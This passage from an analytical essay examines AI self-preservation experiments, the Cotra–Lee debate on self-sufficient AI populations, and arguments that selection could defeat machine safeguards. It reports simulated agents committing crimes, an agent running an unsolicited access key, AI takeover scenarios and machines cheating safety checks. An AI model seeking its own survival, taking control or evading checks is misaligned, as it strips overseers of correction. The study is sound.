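Even if the agent protected column F, it might do so only to finish some other job. In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) tried to detect whether an agent seeks survival for its own sake or as a means to something else. He simulated agents that maximized their time alive and agents that needed to stay alive to collect other rewards. A statistical model of their movements distinguished the two groups perfectly in a small grid world. But it failed in a different world without retraining, and it misclassified between 40% and 75% of agents that imitated the survival-seeking kind.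 Until there is a better method, the simplest check would be to let the agent finish its jobs, give it no new ones, and see whether it still protects column F.

Researchers could also change the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models misbehaved less when researchers removed discussion of AI from the models' training text. Removing everything about survival would be much harder, because the topic appears throughout novels, biology textbooks and ordinary advice about money.

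None of the experiments so far comes close to the test with two counters. In the scarcity simulation, the word "die" and the loss of energy always went together, and the game sentence changed only the wording, not the rules. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop in attacks as a sign that its aggression had been genuine, since it attacked less when it was only playing. The drop fits the other explanation at least as well, because one sentence seems to have changed what the agent did while its real situation stayed the same.

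OpenLife is slightly better evidence, because running out of money would have had real consequences before the allowance began. The agents responded to shortages by waiting, saving and changing their plans. But they had information about their budget and what would happen when it ran out, so their responses could have drawn on human writing about poverty and death. The researchers also chose the point at which an agent counted as dead, so the limit was extrinsic.

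### Finding the problems that matter

In OpenLife, the agents were good at solving problems people gave them but much worse at finding the problems that mattered to their own survival. For example, by day 99 an agent named Sami had written 171 essays and sold one book. Sami concluded in its *170 Essays, 1 Sale* that "staying alive" had come to mean continuing to write, when it should have meant maintaining whatever paid for the writing.

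This would be an important weakness for premise 4, since adaptivity begins with noticing that something is going wrong. But the evidence is thin. Masumori and colleagues didn't give the same agents the same problem both as an assignment and as something to discover. They also point out that the internet gives agents almost no way to earn money, so an agent could have understood its problem perfectly and still run out of money. Websites require phone numbers and proof that the user is human, and sami reported that two writing platforms had shut down its accounts.

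Raising money online is hard for agents even when it is their assignment. In AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), a group of agents raised less in a fundraiser than weaker models had the previous year. AI Village warns against drawing simple conclusions from this, but the result suggests that low earnings aren't a reliable sign that an agent can't identify its own needs.

A fairer test would compare two groups of agents with the same model, tools and access to customers. Researchers would tell one group that its job is to earn $15 a day, and would give the other only a budget and an explanation of what happens when it runs out. If the first group earned much more, the second group's problem would be failing to turn the need for money into a task. If both did equally badly, the cause would probably be the market or the agents' general lack of skill.

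Masumori and colleagues suggest adding a layer that sets goals and passes them to the problem solver as ordinary tasks. This might well increase earnings. But if engineers wrote a fixed rule into that layer, such as keeping the balance above zero, it would resemble the built-in controllers that Barandiaran and colleagues don't count as a system's own regulation. To avoid this, the layer would have to revise its goals based on what happened to the agent.

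### Whether dependence makes autonomy safer

Many AI developers train models not to resist shutdown. Masumori and colleagues propose a different approach, arguing that self-preservation could give agents a reason to cooperate if agents and people need each other to continue. OpenLife agents need money, websites, human help and recognition from other agents, so an agent that harmed the people around it would endanger itself. The researchers report that none of the agents has so far tried to seize resources or escape its limits, but they don't treat this as a guarantee, since people monitored the agents and could stop any of them.

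In another experiment, the company Emergence AI created parallel simulated worlds with ten agents in each and told the agents they had to earn energy to survive. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that the worlds had the same starting conditions but very different outcomes depending on the model. All ten Claude agents survived for 16 days without a crime. The GPT-5 Mini agents were peaceful but never worked out how to earn energy, and they starved within a week. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in four days before their society collapsed, and Gemini's committed 683 in 15 days.

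Needing energy didn't make all these agents cooperative. A defender of the proposal could fairly reply that they needed energy more than they needed one another, so this was the wrong kind of dependence, but that makes the proposal much narrower. A tapeworm depends entirely on its host and still harms it. In the scarcity simulation, an agent could get more energy than a neighbour chose to share only by killing that neighbour. Dependence encourages restraint only when an agent would lose more than it gained by doing harm, and can tell that it would. OpenLife's agents often misjudged what their survival required.

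If the project succeeded, the agents' dependence on people might also provide less safety. The agents now rely on a few researchers who know them and can cut off their funding. An agent with a good income could buy computing from any company willing to sell it, so it would still need customers but would not depend on any particular person or company. It could also make money by fraud.

Relying on strangers has its own risks. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. No serious harm resulted, and the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. But anyone who controls something an agent needs, including someone who wants to misuse the agent, has some control over what it does.

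## Machines that could keep themselves going without people

An OpenLife agent with a large income would still depend on people to make its chips and keep the power on. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the machinery they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

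Cotra describes much of the work this would take in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence:

| Part of the loop | What the machines would have to do |
|---|---|
| Mines | Dig up very pure quartz and other raw materials |
| Chip factories | Turn quartz into silicon wafers and print circuits on them |
| Power and buildings | Build and run power stations and data centres |
| Robots | Make the bodies that do the physical work |
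| Repair | Maintain and eventually replace everything, including the robots |
| Knowledge | Run every process, and invent new ones when supplies or conditions change |

This extends the automated factory's loop of program, robots and chips to mines and power stations. At first the population could grow without new hardware by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would need more mines, factories and power. It might also have to cope with its own heat and pollution, or protect itself from geomagnetic storms.

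The definition depends on what machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. If everyone died while power stations still needed people to repair them, a very capable AI might not be able to build robots before the electricity failed. Cotra expects the gap between having capable AI and having the necessary machines to be short, because companies will want to automate each step as soon as they can. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI's chief executive called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" in October and plans to focus the company's robotics programme on data centres. But robots that built data centres would complete only part of the loop if people still made the chips.

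The economist Philip Trammell suggests a way to measure how nearly closed the loop is. Trammell, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, follows a dollar spent on a machine through the whole supply chain and works out how much of it ends up with the owners of capital. Suppose a robot maker keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, pays 30 cents in wages and spends 50 cents on parts. If the parts maker splits its income equally between profit and wages, and buys nothing itself, the sum is:

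```
capital's share = 0.20 + (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.45
```

If the share reached 100%, nobody in the chain would earn a wage, and the loop would be closed. The share for computers and electronics in the United States is about 40%, excluding taxes, and has stayed flat. This measure is a useful warning against judging progress by demonstrations, but it could also mislead, because the share could reach 99% while the last 1% went to the only people who knew how to fix a vital machine.

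### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Later in 2026, Cotra debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance of such a population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

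Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, explains why she expects it so soon. She defines three thresholds that machines can reach in any field:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines would still produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner only holds a computer back.

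In April 2026 she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, so automating the mines and factories would mostly require building and installing enough machines.

On those figures, research would finish around 2031, leaving about five years for the physical work. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from one robot with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones, and he doesn't think the first such robot is close. The two disagree more about factories and motors than about software, since Lee says he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

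Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but slightly easier to reach. An automated industry that relied on a warehouse of spare gears would produce things without people, but only until the gears ran out.

### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. A human hand has 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to a Fortune (2025) report on the views of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that no amount of spending on training will make the present machines dexterous. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do.

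Recent evidence partly supports each of them. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity. The article also describes OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed to control robots, teaching itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Lee weakens his own argument by conceding that robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

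Humanoid robots at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. By the article's estimate, humanoids won't do harder jobs in car production, such as welding or wiring, for at least eight years. Eight years would be just within Cotra's ten-year timeframe.

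Repair is a bigger problem for her forecast. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and contrasts it with a human body, which can work for decades and heals when someone cuts a finger. For a population without people, frequent breakdowns would be worse than expensive, because robots would have to do all the repairs:

```
share of robots' work spent on repair =
    robot hours needed per repair ÷ hours a robot works between breakdowns
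```

A robot working around the clock does 168 hours of work a week. If each robot needs a new motor every week, and making and fitting one takes 40 robot hours, about a quarter of the robots' work goes into repairs. If it takes 200 hours, counting the mining and manufacturing, the robots can't keep themselves going. Robot makers are working on durability. Reflex, a Brooklyn company, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which a joint bending every two seconds would reach in about 15 months.

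Lee's next doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

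Cotra's first reply works for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but it may not apply to an obscure supplier of valves or solvents. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised this problem, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs together, much as language models learned coding and essay writing together. Trial and error also takes time, and if every human died, the AI would have to master the missing skills before too many of its existing chips failed.

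*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025. Only about 30% went into real work, and the deployments Sellers describes each cover one task in one controlled area.

Output could grow quickly if robots became more useful. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider what would happen if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They think makers could be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robots got all of it. If production reached 10 million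 in 2031 and then doubled every year, four years of it would come to:

```
10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 150 million humanoids
```

That is seven years from the jump in demand, well under Lee's 10 to 20. Denain and Rivière also mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would speed things up later. But the calculation assumes that the breakthrough comes by 2027 and that a robot lasts at least four years. If robots wore out after one year, no more than about 80 million would ever be working at once. Brooks warns more generally that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting it to work at first.

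Lee's doubt about repair is the most important, because the need for repair limits how many robots there are and how much useful work each one does. A more intelligent AI might design motors that last longer, but somebody would still have to test them long enough to find out whether they do.

A self-sustaining system might also not need robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent AI could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which would need neither hands nor reducers. Such machines would be much more like bacteria than a chip factory is. Lee accepts that AI could do this but thinks it could take decades.

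### When a few people remain

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how that number falls, because the last few people may matter a great deal. An AI that needed a million workers would have to keep the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needed only a thousand, it might get by with volunteers or people it had coerced.

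The remaining workers might not need any expertise. They could wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He disagrees about the number of workers, and thinks it would take tens of millions. A robot may do 99% of a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest, and the jobs are far apart. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine.

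Because of this disagreement, Cotra and Lee would also look for different signs of progress. Cotra would look for automation of any kind taking over more of the chain. Lee expects specialized machines to keep needing people for the last few percent, so he would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots, which could replace those people.

### What would be autonomous

Nobody could say that a self-sufficient AI population had organism-like autonomy without first saying what "it" was. There are at least three candidates:

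| Candidate | What keeps it going |
|---|---|
| One robot | Factories and other robots, which it helps to maintain in a small way |
| One AI model | Computers that the rest of the population builds and repairs |
| The whole industrial population | Its own mines, factories, power stations and robots |

A single robot would be much like a red blood cell, which carries oxygen for the body but has no nucleus and can't renew itself. A single model couldn't renew itself either, and the population might delete it when a better one became available. Only the whole population would have closure of constraints, because its chips, robots and factories would all renew one another. It would also be precarious, since its parts would decay if this renewal stopped.

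The population might still not be an individual. If thousands of separate AI systems traded ore, gears and electricity, each pursuing its own business, the result could be more like a forest than an organism, with nothing to detect a threat to the whole. But if they jointly monitored the supply of reducers and closed less important factories to protect it, the population would regulate itself much as a hungry bacterium does. Cotra's definition covers both kinds of population.

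It differs from organism-like autonomy in two other ways. First, the population must be able to multiply, which closure doesn't require, so a factory that could rebuild itself for centuries but couldn't build a second factory would fail Cotra's test. Second, her test concerns what would happen if people died, so a population that was able to maintain itself could pass even while technicians were still doing half the repairs.

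### Hossaini's dangerous but unintelligent machines

Cotra's machines need to be extremely capable, but Hossaini worries about less capable ones and argues that people who fear superintelligence are mistaken about where the danger lies. Zebra mussels have spread through lakes and damaged them without planning anything, and bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do.

Hossaini combines several of Stuart Kauffman's definitions to define an autonomous agent as a self-producing system that can reproduce and can capture energy to run at least one work cycle. This definition doesn't require intelligence. He also gives examples of simple systems that solve hard problems through how they interact with their surroundings. Bees can do numerical tasks without any concept of number, because the way they fly past a target simplifies what they see. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot with a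 small neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and recognize objects, helped by its limited vision and movement. Hossaini argues that such a machine could spread like an invasive species if it could make its own replacements.

The examples show that useful behaviour can require little intelligence, but none of the machines among them reproduces. Mussels find what they need dissolved or floating in the water, while a robot needs motors and chips that take a worldwide industry to make. A mindless machine that reproduces is therefore unlikely to appear by accident. Very capable engineers or AI might still design one that could then run without much intelligence, which is the more realistic version of his warning.

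Hossaini proposes rules based on physical measurements, since people disagree about morality and may not be able to teach it to machines. One rule would limit machines' ability to gather energy directly from their surroundings. It is easy to check against examples:

| Machine | Gathers its own energy? | Makes more of its own kind? | Would the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar garden light | Yes | No | Yes |
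| Ordinary data centre | No, it buys electricity | No | No |
| Self-copying computer virus | No, it uses its victims' electricity | It copies its files | No |
| Factory on mains electricity that builds more factories | No | Yes | No |
| Solar-powered factory that builds more factories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit would apply to a harmless garden light but miss a self-reproducing factory that bought its electricity. It would also miss programs like the prototype virus Clark describes in *Import AI 467*, which researchers have already built. The virus runs AI models on the computers it infects to work out how to infect others. Hossaini mistakenly treats the ability to seek energy as self-production. A rule aimed at machines that build more of their own hardware, whatever their power source, would fit his concern much better.

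He also wants energy audits of digital systems, as part of a search for agents that may already have emerged on the internet. He compares this to the search for radio signals from aliens, and suggests borrowing containment methods from the study of epidemics. Audits could find machines that use far more power than their owners expect, but small differences would be hard to see. If an audit of a 100-megawatt data centre accounted for 99% of its electricity, the remaining megawatt could run about a thousand servers at a kilowatt each. An unexplained load might also come from a faulty fan or someone secretly mining cryptocurrency. An audit wouldn't detect a program that stayed within a server's normal power consumption.

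### Whether selection would override the designers' goals

A self-sufficient industry might begin with goals that suited people perfectly. According to an argument that its defenders call substrate-needs convergence, evolution among the machines' own parts would eventually override those goals. It has six steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machinery has to keep making new parts.
2. The new parts, and the code they store, always vary.
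3. Some variants last longer or spread further because of their effects on the world.
4. Selection responds to all such effects, while any control system can detect, predict and correct only a few of them.
5. Machines need different conditions from people and can survive in places that would kill us.
6. Selection therefore favours variants that make the world better for machines and, in the end, unlivable for people.

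"Code" here includes any stable arrangement of hardware as well as software. A slightly different chip layout could spread because it happened to suit the factory, without anybody choosing it. Defenders compare this process to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that exploits the abilities of a much cleverer animal. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, and when a cat eats one, the parasite completes its life cycle.

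They also deny that evolution has to be slow. Software can spread between existing machines in seconds, and a learning system produces new variants that are far better than random ones. A variant that starts as one in a million and gains 1% on its rivals in each round of copying makes up half the population after about 1,400 rounds. That is about 1,400 years if each round takes a year, but under four years if each takes a day.

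The same sum shows what a control system could do. If inspectors removed 2% of the variant's copies in every round, it would shrink:

```
1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99
```

The inspectors would only have to recognize the variant and remove it faster than it spread, not predict everything it might do. Defenders would answer that the variants most likely to spread are the ones inspectors fail to recognize.

Some critics reply that error correction could stop the system's goals from drifting, since computers already copy software almost perfectly. Defenders of the drift argument accept that a machine can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored original. But a self-sufficient system has to keep learning, and it has no stored original for something it has only just learned. Harmful behaviour can also stay hidden in a neural network until a particular input triggers it. This is a good answer for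 the system as a whole, but it is less convincing for a small set of goals and safety checks, which engineers could keep fixed while everything else changed.

Redundancy would make those checks more reliable. If five safeguards each failed once in a hundred cases, and their failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in ten billion. Defenders say that redundancy works for aircraft because engineers understand what has to stay safe and conditions are fairly stable, but that in machinery that kept rebuilding itself, one unforeseen change could defeat all five safeguards at once. The failures might be related in this way, but engineers can reduce that risk by making the safeguards work differently from one another.

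Another objection is that intelligent beings can choose restraint. Most Hindus in India, for example, don't eat cattle, although they could. An AI civilization might have a similar culture and leave the living world alone. Defenders reply that cattle and people need much the same environment, and that a few thousand years of Hinduism is very short in evolutionary terms. They add that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because any group that broke the rule could keep growing. But not every member of a society needs to show restraint if the others can stop those who don't.

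Critics also ask why a single, unified AI would evolve at all, since it would have no rivals. Defenders answer that its parts would still form a changing population. The human body's cells also vary and sometimes become cancerous, yet most bodies keep working for decades. Defenders reply that evolution preserved the immune system because it helps the body, whereas a safeguard that protects people would use the machines' resources without helping them, so selection would tend to remove it. Designers could try to change that by making safeguards necessary for upkeep, for example by having factories supply spare parts only to machines that passed a safety check. Selection would then favour machines that passed, including any that cheated.

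Defenders expect the process to take at most a few hundred years. They support this partly by calculating that, if energy use keeps growing as it has for the past thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead within 400 years. That growth would have to stop much earlier, because ordinary chips and solder would fail too. The calculation also counts against the sixth step. Machines can tolerate some conditions that people can't, but data centres use a lot of energy to keep cool, so a hotter planet would be bad for them as well.

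The first three steps are plausible for any industry that maintains itself, and they give designers a reason not to assume that goals will last just because they were right at the start. But the conclusion also requires selection to overcome every form of control, always and everywhere. Whether it would depends on how fast harmful variants spread and how many the controls catch, and the argument includes no estimate of either.

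### Self-sufficiency and goals as separate dangers

Trammell distinguishes machines that do damage because someone told them to from machines that seek to do it and get out of control. Self-sufficiency makes both worse. An automated industry with no aims beyond its instructions could still be very dangerous if it were told to cover a coast with factories. People could normally stop such a project by refusing to repair it or by cutting off its supplies, but neither would work once the machines made their own supplies.

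An AI with goals of its own could be dangerous long before it can keep itself going without people, just as some human tyrants hold power while depending on farmers and electricians. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work, so she doesn't want anyone to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

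Dependence on people gives an AI one reason for restraint. As Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves. As with the OpenLife agents, though, this would deter only an AI that wanted to survive and understood how much it relied on people.
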